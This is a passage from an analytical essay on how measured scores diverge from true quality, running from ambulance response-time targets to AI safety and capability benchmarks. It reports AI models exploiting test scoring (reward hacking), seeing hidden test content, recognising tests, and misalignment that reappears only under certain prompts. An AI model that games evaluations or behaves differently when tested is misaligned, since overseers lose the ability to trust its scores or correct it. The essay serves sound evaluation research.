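Between the top and bottom rows, the measured score rises by 41% while the true value falls by 23%. The loss at *λ* = 0.5 is small because effort on candour has diminishing returns, and the system still puts in the first bit of effort, which does the most good.

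Wang and Huang prove that every unmeasured dimension gets less effort than it should, provided the evaluation measures at least one dimension and the best division of effort gives some to every dimension. They also offer a "distortion index" for predicting problems before a system's release. The index is a dimension's effective weight divided by its true value, and they state that a measured dimension gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1.

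That rule fails in the example. The index for accuracy is 1, yet its effort rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the reward weight were 0.9, the index at *λ* = 0.5 would be 0.95, and accuracy would still get 0.78 of the effort, although under the rule it should get too little. A developer therefore has to compare a dimension's index with those of the other dimensions, not with 1.

With that correction, the model plausibly explains sycophancy in chatbots. People who rate answers may struggle to tell a pleasing wrong answer from an unwelcome right one. The reward then gives too much weight to pleasing the user relative to being accurate, and training shifts effort toward pleasing the user.

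### Does distortion grow as coverage shrinks?

Wang and Huang make the stronger claim that distortion grows as AI agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality (whether the agent uses it correctly), and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Evaluators who can check five dimensions per tool would cover up to 91% of them with 10 tools, but at most 10% with 100.

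Their assumptions imply that coverage falls, although many of the pairs may hardly matter, but not that distortion grows. The proof relies on an earlier proposition, which shows that partial measurement causes some loss but not that measuring less causes more loss. If evaluators measure nothing, every effective weight is (1 − *λ*)*w*, so all the weights shrink by the same factor and the system still divides its effort exactly as it should.

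The effect of partial coverage depends on how the reward weight changes. The next table extends the example to 300 dimensions of equal value, with *λ* = 0.5. In the middle column, each measured dimension keeps a reward weight of 1. In the last column, the measured dimensions share a fixed total reward of 300, so each one's weight grows as their number falls.

| Share of dimensions measured | Loss if each keeps a weight of 1 | Loss if they share a fixed total |
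|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none |
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 33% | 6% | 18% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |
| 0% | none | none |

If each dimension has a fixed weight, the loss peaks when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions, then shrinks as it covers more. If the total weight is fixed instead, the loss keeps growing until the evaluation covers every dimension.

Wang and Huang do not address this problem. They list situations where their model does not apply, such as an evaluation that covers everything or an AI system that ignores the evaluation, but they do not list measuring nothing. They come closest when they reply to people who think a single overall score could cover every interaction. They count such a score as one measured dimension and argue that it leaves almost everything else uncontrolled. But uncontrolled effort is not necessarily misdirected, because the system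 in their model still gives some weight to the true goal. They also accept that effort on one dimension can benefit a related, unmeasured one, which reduces the distortion.

The fixed total is probably closer to how developers train AI. A training run can apply the same total pressure to one score as to ten, so each measured dimension gets more pressure when there are fewer of them. The zero loss without any measurement also offers limited reassurance, since an AI system that nobody had trained or tested would be unlikely to share its developer's goals. The claim may therefore be right about real agents, but Wang and Huang have not proved it.

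The table also shows that a developer can reduce the loss from low coverage by keeping each measured dimension at its original weight, instead of basing the whole reward on the measured dimensions. At 10% coverage, this cuts the loss from 45% to 4%. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise conclude that the harder it is to measure the rest of an employee's job, the weaker the incentive should be for the part the employer can measure.

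### The eight-minute ambulance target

The government's star ratings for England's ambulance services rewarded some results much more than others. They gave great weight to reaching life-threatening calls within 8 minutes, less to how quickly ambulances reached other emergency calls, and none to reaching those other calls within 8 minutes. Bevan and Hamblin report how many of the 31 services (32 in the first year) met each standard.

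| Standard | Role in star ratings | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of life-threatening calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | key target | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | minor target until 2004 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
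| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row shows neither improvement nor a general decline. Wang and Huang's model would predict a decline because it assumes a fixed budget of effort. Real organisations can add to their budgets, and some did. In Essex, for example, new managers bought vehicles and improved staffing.

Results on the minor target are better evidence that effort moved. Between 2001–02 and 2003–04, the number of services that met it fell from 18 to 11, while the number that met the main 8-minute target rose from 13 to 22. However, the way calls were classified could produce the same pattern. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms classed a call as life-threatening if an ambulance could reach it in time and as less urgent if not, though inspectors confirmed this only once. This would put the slow calls in the less urgent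 group even if no ambulance changed its route.

The target also affected which services improved. Between 2000–01 and 2004–05, the lowest share of life-threatening calls that any service reached within 8 minutes rose from 42% to 68%, while the highest rose only from 87% to 88%. Services gained little in the ratings by going far beyond the 75% target. Bevan and Hood call this a threshold effect and mention strong allegations that some services reached the threshold by moving ambulance depots from the countryside to towns. If so, people in rural areas would have waited longer while the overall figure improved.

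Bevan and Hood argue that a government that sees only the target figures can't tell whether a service really succeeded, neglected unmeasured work, met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, or reported false data. Nobody audited the figures systematically, but inspectors could detect the "corrected" times because the services had recorded a time for every call.

More evidence of misreporting emerged after the star ratings ended in 2005. In 2006, whistle-blowers at one service contacted the health service's counter-fraud team, and an audit found that 6 of the 31 services had recorded response times wrongly for the most serious calls. Some had started the clock late, and others had downgraded a call's urgency after the ambulance arrived, to match the time it had taken. The national figure for that year fell once officials adjusted for the errors. A separate audit found that control-room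 staff in Wiltshire had changed the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

Even accurate response times could hide a worse service. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes a later rule that gave call handlers 60 seconds to assess a call and send a vehicle. To be sure of meeting the 8-minute target, they often sent several vehicles to the same patient, and one in four vehicles turned back before arriving. Some patients also had a hidden wait for treatment because the vehicle sent to them could not take them to hospital.

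## How can an AI system score well on a safety test without being safer?

Training can stop an AI model from behaving badly on the kind of prompt that a safety test uses but leave the behaviour in place elsewhere, even when the developer is honestly trying to fix the model. Similarly, English ambulance services improved on the calls that counted most in their ratings, while fewer of them met the standard for other calls.

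### Bad behaviour that returns in some contexts

In 2025 researchers found that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

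*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways to prevent misalignment. The first mixes harmless examples into the bad training data. The second trains the model on harmless conversations afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, such as telling the model to play an evil assistant. This is meant to make the model link the behaviour to the instruction and stop behaving that way when the instruction is absent.

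The team then asked each model eight standard questions for detecting emergent misalignment, such as how to make a quick buck. They also asked versions that resembled the training data. For most models trained on insecure code, they did this by adding a "coding prompt", an instruction to put the answer into a code template. Another AI model judged which answers were misaligned.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, questions resembling the training data |
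|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

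After harmless data was mixed into its training, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time with the coding prompt. A developer who relied on the standard questions would miss this and conclude that the harmless data had almost solved the problem. The prompt alone does not explain the misaligned answers, because the original GPT-4o gave none with it.

The standard questions also barely distinguish a model trained on 20% insecure code from one trained on 90%. For GPT-4o, the difference was small even with the coding prompt (22.3% against 25.0%). On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code, so adding harmless data could make those answers worse.

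The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, the team trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the trained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The model matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, so that benchmark would not have revealed the problem either.

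Later training on harmless conversations worked much better. The rate with the coding prompt was then 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it but still very low. If that figure covers all three of the team's training runs, it amounts to about ten answers out of 2,400.

Inoculation prompting had the least predictable results. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with this method looked safe when given no special instructions, but gave misaligned answers when told to be honest or seek the truth. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original model.

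The team also ran a test with a small set of examples that had taught GPT-4.1 to claim to be Adolf Hitler in 31% of its answers when asked its name. With inoculation, most of the models almost never made this claim, but they made it nearly every time when the team added the inoculation instruction back. Instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the behaviour back in some models. A different inoculation instruction worked much better, and only very similar wording brought the behaviour back. A developer therefore can't use the success of one inoculation prompt to predict how another will work.

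Anthropic has started using inoculation prompting to train its Claude models, and its researchers reported that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%. Anthropic's training differs from most of these experiments because the model learns from its own answers and reasons before answering. Dubiński and colleagues found that both differences help. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning in the training data reduced it from 18.4% to 3.1%.

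The team thinks all three interventions may still be worth using, as long as developers know their limits. This seems right. A model that misbehaves only in certain contexts is safer than one that misbehaves everywhere, but less safe than its test score suggests. For example, if a tenth of the standard questions came with the coding prompt, GPT-4o with 20% insecure code would have an overall misalignment rate of at least 2.2%, more than six times the rate without the prompt.

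These were small, artificial experiments. The team chose the bad data deliberately and did not test reinforcement learning, which companies use heavily. But they found the effect with as little as 5% insecure code. Real training data comes from many sources, so it could also contain some bad examples, and a developer unaware of them is unlikely to guess which cue to test. Nobody knows how common such hidden problems are in commercial models.

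### Test questions in the training data

A model can also score well because its training data included the test, which is called contamination. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, found contamination and gaming among the recurring complaints. They looked for studies that criticise benchmarks, so their review shows what can go wrong but not how often.

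*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured how many questions from 20 benchmarks of general ability had leaked into four models that anyone can download. It counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and its official answer when neither was in the prompt. By this strict standard, 96% of HumanEval's programming problems had leaked into Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. The paper then recalculated every score, marking leaked questions as wrong.

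| Model | Developer | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Baidu | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | Xiaomi | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | Tencent | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | DeepSeek | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. But the new score underestimates its ability, because the model could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. The published figures also show its accuracy on the unleaked questions. On OpenBookQA, a science test, 14.6% of the questions had not leaked, and correct answers to these made up 14.2% of the whole test, so the model answered about 97% of them correctly, compared with 98.6% overall. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it answered about 86% of the unleaked questions correctly, compared with 91% overall.

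Leaks may therefore have raised ERNIE's average by much less than 16.6 points. But the model may also have seen the other questions in training, since it can learn from a question without being able to recite it. New questions of the same difficulty would give a better estimate of the leaks' effect.

Contamination is especially misleading when a test has other flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting its scores on a popular benchmark of 500 programming problems. The company found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. It also examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions or checked for features the problem never mentioned.

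That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model can't pass them by ordinary skill, the highest score it can earn fairly is about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. A score above that limit would be evidence that the model had seen the answers. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

Contamination could affect a safety test even more easily than these tests of ability, because the model has no complicated answer to remember. Refusing is the right response to every harmful prompt. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that the safety filter with the best score on public prompts classified 91.0% of them correctly, but only 33.8% of newly written ones. The new prompts were also more subtle, so the gap does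 not prove contamination.

A larger comparison is more reassuring about rankings. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested 24 models on newly generated prompts and compared the results with existing benchmarks. The rank correlation between the new results and the average of nine existing safety tests was about zero (−0.016), mainly because two of the nine tested for offensive language instead of refusal. For the other seven, the correlation was 0.67. If contamination had badly distorted the refusal scores, the old and new rankings would probably have agreed less well.

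In Google's Gemma-3 family, the gap between the smallest and largest models was 1.1 points on the existing tests and 8.3 points on the new prompts, with the largest model less safe. Most models score close to 100% on the existing tests, which leaves little room for differences to show. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study that found this problem to a high degree in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. But Deniz and colleagues also favoured prompts on which models disagreed, which tends to widen the gaps. The 8.3-point gap is therefore good evidence of a difference that the existing tests missed, but it doesn't reliably show how large that difference would be in ordinary use.

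### Training for the tested task

A developer can raise a model's score without using any test questions, by training it on similar ones. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied versions of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B that developers had trained further to improve its reasoning. According to the published results, this training raised scores by an average of 27 points.

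Wang and Heckel then briefly trained every version, including the original, on the test's format, using one solved example and the test questions without their answers. The original model improved so much that the 27-point gap almost disappeared. Most of the apparent gain in reasoning was therefore familiarity with the task. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers and kept its lead.

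Wang and Heckel also checked whether the short course was itself a way of training to the test. They trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models had not simply adapted to particular questions.

A model's familiarity with a task is useful to people who need that exact task done, but it is a problem when they use the model's score to predict how it will do on something else. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that two models scored lower on 89 familiar programming tasks when the tasks were changed slightly. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of the drop may be because the changed tasks were harder. Testing programmers who had seen neither version would show how much of the drop this explains.

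Kimi-K3.1-Pro may also have had access to test content. On 9 of 63 tasks in another benchmark, it mentioned requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests. An earlier model, Kimi-K3, did so on one task. An AI judge made these counts from a single attempt at each task, so they are rough.

Safety training can have the same narrow effect. Dubiński and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by MacDiarmid and others on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but when the models worked as agents, up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests. Anyone who saw only the chat results would have thought the training had worked completely.

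### Shortcuts in the scoring

Some tests give high scores to systems that have not done the task. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor to look for such flaws in ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. The auditor got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task, and found 219 flaws in total.

*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported on an earlier round of the audit in April, when the team's agent scored 73% on OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer. By May the score was above 90%. The audit's ten benchmarks also included SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended in February as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

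These results show how far a score could rise without any real work. They don't measure how inflated published scores are, because an auditor that searches for flaws will find more than a model that is trying to do the task. But ordinary models do use shortcuts. Wang, Li and colleagues cite tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the scoring in more than 30% of runs. They also cite a programming model, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers reported a score of 81.4%. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers, and without the copied answers its score would have been about 61%.

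Repairing the flaws helped less than it first seemed to. After one round of repairs, the original shortcuts almost stopped working, but the auditor found new ones, so the share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Further repairs to those four brought the share below 10% on each, and to zero on two.

Scores can also be wrong when nobody exploits the test. Kang's *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* reports that an agent that did nothing beat OpenAI's o3-mini on TAU-bench, another benchmark for agents. Kang also found that 31% of one company's AI-written programs that had been marked correct were wrong.

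A safety study's conclusions can depend on its scoring method. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used an AI judge to decide whether models had refused a request. Searching for typical refusal phrases instead would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

### The same model under different conditions

Gringras also measured how much the test setup affects safety scores, using six leading models and more than 60,000 scored answers. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked some questions both as multiple choice and with no answer options. Without the options, safety scores were 4.8 points higher for bias and 19.6 points higher for sycophancy.

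Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because an AI judge marked the open answers and a program marked the multiple-choice ones. Either way, a developer could report a safety improvement of almost 20 points without changing the model.

Companies often run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that organises its work, for example by dividing a task among several copies of the model. Two of the three scaffolds Gringras tested lowered the average safety score by less than one point. The third, which split up each question and combined the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in 14.

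This does not necessarily mean that dividing up work makes models less safe. The third scaffold usually lost the answer options when it split a question, so the copies of the model were effectively answering a different kind of question. In another experiment, a scaffold gave each copy the full question. The score on multiple-choice questions was 70.2% with or without the scaffold. On open questions, it was 76.1% with the scaffold and 76.6% without.

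The averages hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so no standard correction could convert a score from one setup to the other. Gringras therefore recommends testing every configuration that people will use, and advises against basing a release decision on one combined safety score.

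Setup also affects scores on tests of ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Gringras found that scores were 9.2 points higher with answer options than without. Adding answer options can therefore make a model look both less safe and more capable.

Models also increasingly recognise tests, so a better safety score may partly reflect the test instead of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

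## Can a test be designed so that gaming it does not pay?

Most ways of inflating a score depend on knowing what the test contains. A developer cannot memorise questions it has never seen, and training only for the tested tasks is risky if it cannot tell which tasks those are. An evaluator can therefore try to remove the incentive for gaming by keeping part of the test secret. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out when this succeeds against developers who shift their effort to whatever is measured, but it does not cover memorised questions.

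### A game with missing tasks

They model testing as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Behind it is a list of all the tasks that matter to society, each with a weight for how much it matters. The evaluator knows some of these tasks and the developer knows some, and the two sets may overlap. Some tasks may be unknown to both. The evaluator wants the best weighted average performance across the whole list, while the developer wants the highest published score. The game has three steps:

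1. The evaluator announces a scoring rule and a way of choosing the test's tasks, which may involve chance.
2. The developer sees both, then trains its model.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

Suppose ten tasks matter equally and the evaluator can test four of them. If the evaluator publishes those four, the developer has no reason to work on the other six. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome when the evaluator's list is incomplete. For any such set, they construct a missing task that some other model would do best, and give it enough weight to outweigh the rest. The theorem shows only that a published test can fail. If skill at the four tasks carried over to the other six, publishing them would do no harm.

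Now suppose the evaluator keeps the four tasks secret and announces that it will score the model on just one of them, drawn at random. The developer's best response is to maximise the model's average performance over every task it thinks the evaluator might have, weighted by how likely it considers each one. If it thinks the evaluator could have any of eight tasks, it will train for all eight. Secrecy thus gives it a reason to work on tasks the evaluator cannot test, but only because it wrongly believes the evaluator might test them. A developer that guessed the four tasks correctly would train for the same four as before.

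Truong and colleagues also limit how much the evaluator can lose, compared with the best possible model:

loss ≤ 4*B* × distance between the developer's beliefs and what matters

*B* is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task. The distance is the total variation distance, which is the share of weight that must be moved to turn the developer's beliefs into the true weights. In the example, the developer gives 12.5% of the weight to each of eight tasks, while the true weights are 10% for each of the ten. The distance is 0.2, so the loss is at most 0.8*B*.

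The loss can never exceed *B*, so the formula is uninformative once the distance reaches one quarter. For example, if the developer had thought of only seven of the ten tasks, the distance would be 0.3 and the formula would give 1.2*B*.

The limit is looser than it needs to be because one step of the proof counts the same difference twice. Correcting this gives a limit of 2*B* times the distance, which is informative up to a distance of one half. That limit is still too loose in the example with eight tasks, where the developer can lose at most *B* on each of the two tasks it ignores, so the true maximum is 0.2*B*.

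A uniform draw is a poor choice when some tasks matter far more than others. Suppose one task in 1,000, such as refusing to help build a biological weapon, matters as much as all the others together. A developer that expects a uniform draw will give that task 0.1% of the weight instead of 50%, a distance of about one half. The evaluator would do better to draw tasks in proportion to their importance and to announce this in advance.

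### Noise against leakage

A score based on one random task is too noisy for a leaderboard. Drawing more tasks reduces the noise, but if the evaluator repeats the test every week or month, the developer also learns more about the evaluator's pool of tasks from each draw.

Both effects have formulas. If the evaluator holds *N* tasks and a model's scores on them have a standard deviation of *σ*, a draw of *k* tasks gives an average with this standard error:

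*σ*/√*k* × √((*N* − *k*)/(*N* − 1))

After *t* rounds the developer has seen *kt* draws. If there are *F* tasks in all, the limit on the loss becomes:

4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + *F*)

The table applies these formulas to a case with 1,000 tasks in all, of which the evaluator holds 200.

| Tasks drawn per round | Error in each score | Limit on the loss after ten rounds | Limit with the corrected proof |
|---|---|---|---|
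| 1 | 1.00*σ* | 0.04*B* | 0.02*B* |
| 10 | 0.31*σ* | 0.36*B* | 0.18*B* |
| 25 | 0.19*σ* | 0.80*B* | 0.40*B* |
| 50 | 0.12*σ* | uninformative (1.33*B*) | 0.67*B* |

If *σ* is 20 points, drawing 10 tasks leaves an error of about 6 points and drawing 50 leaves about 2.5. These figures cover only the error from choosing tasks at random. The test's settings can also change a score, and drawing more tasks would not remove that error. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an analysis by the research group Epoch AI in which one model's score varied between 74% and 80% depending on the settings.

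The limits on the loss depend on generous assumptions. The developer must know all 1,000 tasks, start with correct beliefs about their importance, and trust those beliefs as much as it would trust 1,000 observations. If it trusted them only as much as 100 observations, the limit for 10 tasks a round would be 2*B*, which is too large to constrain the loss.

A real developer might well learn faster. With 50 tasks a round, it would see about 189 of the evaluator's 200 tasks within ten rounds. With 10 a round, it would see about 80, and about 20 of the 100 draws would be repeats. If the evaluator drew from all 1,000 tasks, only about 4 would be repeats, so a developer could tell from the number of repeats that the test was small.

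### Adding newly discovered tasks

Leaked information helps the developer only while it stays true. Truong and colleagues therefore propose that the evaluator keep looking for tasks it has neglected, for example by reviewing what the test covers and reading users' reports of failures. In each round, the evaluator would move a share *ρ* of the test's weight to the neglected tasks it has found.

This makes the developer's old observations go out of date, so its useful knowledge levels off at *k*/*ρ* observations. With 10 tasks a round and a *ρ* of 0.1, that is 100 observations, so the limit on the loss never rises above the 0.36*B* in the table. An evaluator that drew 50 tasks a round would have to shift half the test's weight every round to get the same protection.

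The test also comes closer to measuring what matters, so a developer that learns its content perfectly does less damage by training for it. Each round multiplies the original bias by 1 − *ρ*. At a *ρ* of 0.1, the bias falls to a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds, which is about five months for a weekly test and 22 years for a yearly one. Some bias remains because each correction adds a cluster of tasks around one gap instead of a balanced selection.

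Few evaluators update their tests that quickly. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large collection of public benchmarks run from Stanford University, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while other researchers produced hundreds a year.

The team tested these ideas in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects. They used 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills and build a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew about only four of the skills, which left it with 90 tasks. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills.

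The resulting model stayed well short of the best possible one when the evaluator published its tasks, no matter how many it published. When the evaluator drew the tasks in secret, a developer that knew about all eight skills and practised on enough tasks produced a model close to the best possible one. Secrecy helped less when the developer knew about fewer skills or had fewer practice tasks.

The team then ran the test for 200 rounds. Without corrections, the evaluator's loss kept growing, and drawing more tasks per round made it grow faster. When the evaluator shifted 10% or 20% of the test each round, the loss rose at first and then fell. The total loss over all rounds varied about ninetyfold between good and bad combinations of *k* and *ρ*. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and updating slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default.

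They also give a formula for the best number of tasks to draw:

*k* = *σρF* / (√(*ρF*) − *σ*)

For two correction rates, the formula recommended about 10 and 12 tasks, while the best numbers in the simulation were 3 and 34. They consider the formula serviceable, partly because a wide range of task counts did almost equally well at the higher rate. But it is only a rough guide, and it adds noise and lost performance together, treating a unit of each as equally bad.

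The questions and answers came from real models, but the developer's behaviour was simulated, so the experiment cannot show how companies would respond. The simulation also assumed a fixed capacity, whereas real models' ability scores tend to rise together, so neglecting some skills would probably be penalised less in practice. The assumption fits better for safety properties that trade off against each other, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

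### What other defences stop

A secret draw is one of several defences, and most of the others deal with a different kind of gaming.

| Defence | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret random draw | Training only for published tasks | Neglect of tasks the developer does not expect |
| Ladder leaderboard or reusable holdout | Working out the answers from repeated scores | Training for the tested kind of task |
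| Renewed questions | Memorising the questions | Training for the tested kind of task, unless the kinds change too |
| Equal practice before the test | Gaining an edge through extra practice | Neglect of untested tasks |
| Many metrics with minimum bars | Making up for one failure with another success | Neglect of anything the metrics omit |
| Outside audits | False reports and faulty scoring | Harms the auditors do not look for |

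Limiting what each score reveals can make a test harder to game, because a developer can learn about a hidden test just by submitting answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports an exact score each time. A developer submits 1,000 sheets of random answers, flips every answer on the sheets that scored below half, and then takes the majority answer to each question. The final sheet will get about 79% right without the developer seeing a single question.

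*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that prevents this by displaying a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. If the first random sheet scores 50% and the margin is three points, only about 3% of later sheets will change the displayed score. After one does, almost none will. The reusable holdout, which *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) credits to Dwork and others, has a similar aim. It lets analysts check their results against hidden data many times, but adds noise and reveals little unless the hidden data contradict what they have already found.

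These methods need large tests. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of questions a Ladder needs grows with the number of accounts and with the cube of the precision, so halving the error takes about eight times as many questions. The basic Ladder is open to some attacks. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that a variant based on repeated resampling resisted one of them better on data from a medical prediction contest.

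Ordinary hidden tests stayed surprisingly reliable for years. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) describes studies in which researchers built new versions of two famous image-recognition tests. Models' scores on the old and new versions were closely related, even after many years of reusing the old ones. Blum and Hardt suggest one reason. If researchers use a hidden test only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best, they are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

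Language models are harder to test this way. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) points out that older benchmarks usually came with a fixed training set, whereas language-model developers choose their own training data. The Ladder does not stop them from preparing for a kind of task, because they can do so without learning anything from the scores.

**Private and renewed questions.** *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that benchmarks now commonly have a public part for practice and a private part for the official score, and that their owners regularly replace questions. Fresh questions expose memorisation. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a study in which some models in the Phi and Mistral families were up to 13% less accurate on new problems written to match those in GSM8K.

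There is less evidence that keeping a test private keeps it useful for longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) checked 60 benchmarks for saturation, meaning that the five best models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably. It found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and concludes that evaluators should not rely on secrecy alone.

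That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison behind it is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four had been saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could have been anywhere from about 7% to 93%. A benchmark can also become saturated without being gamed, since the top models may all be able to do the task well. There is better evidence that larger tests were less saturated and older ones somewhat more so. Akhtar and colleagues recommend making tests larger and renewing them regularly.

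Fresh questions also do not prevent selective reporting. On Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where users keep supplying new questions, some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a real lead of that size would win about 64% of votes. Developers can get this gain without knowing the questions, because the highest of ten noisy scores is usually a lucky one. An evaluator can prevent this by requiring developers to commit to one version before the test, or by publishing every result.

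Truong and colleagues' game has only one developer, while Chen and colleagues study several who compete for places on a leaderboard and can pay for extra training that helps only on that benchmark. They prove that if the competition settles, the better models rank higher and nobody does any extra training. The last-placed developer does none because it gains nothing from training that doesn't move it up. The developer above it then has no need to defend its place, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to the top. But the competition never settles if a developer can overtake the next model for less than the higher place is worth.

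One remedy is for the evaluator to train every model on the same practice material before testing it. Extra practice helps less and less, so a developer that has secretly trained for the test gains little. Chen and colleagues studied five sizes of the model Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They estimated that 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking without shared practice, compared with 384,668 after 3,000 steps of shared practice.

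The second number is an extrapolation. The team measured training only up to 3,000 steps and extended the fitted curves more than a hundredfold. They also used a model's size as a stand-in for its true quality. The direction of the effect is plausible and fits Wang and Heckel's results with mathematics models.

This remedy works better for tests of ability than for tests of safety. If an evaluator trained every model to refuse dangerous requests before testing whether it refuses them, it would be scoring a model that no customer will use. Developers would also have to let the evaluator retrain their models.

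A test can use many metrics, with a separate minimum bar for each kind of harm. This prevents trade-offs between harms, but it gives no reason to improve beyond the bar, as with the ambulance services' 75% target. Harms without a metric still get no attention.

Chance also matters more as the number of bars grows. If a sound model has a 5% chance of failing each of ten bars through bad luck, and the results are independent, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. If the developer may keep submitting new versions, an unsafe model with a 5% chance of passing each time has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Bars therefore need a limit on retries as well as error margins.

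An evaluator that combines metrics into one score can discourage gaming by keeping the weights secret. In a 2018 economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, an employer tells a worker that it will choose at random between two sets of weights for the worker's tasks. The worker then has to spread their effort across the tasks. This can work better than the best scheme with disclosed weights if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which tasks they find easy. An AI company that cares only about its average result would have less reason to spread its effort.

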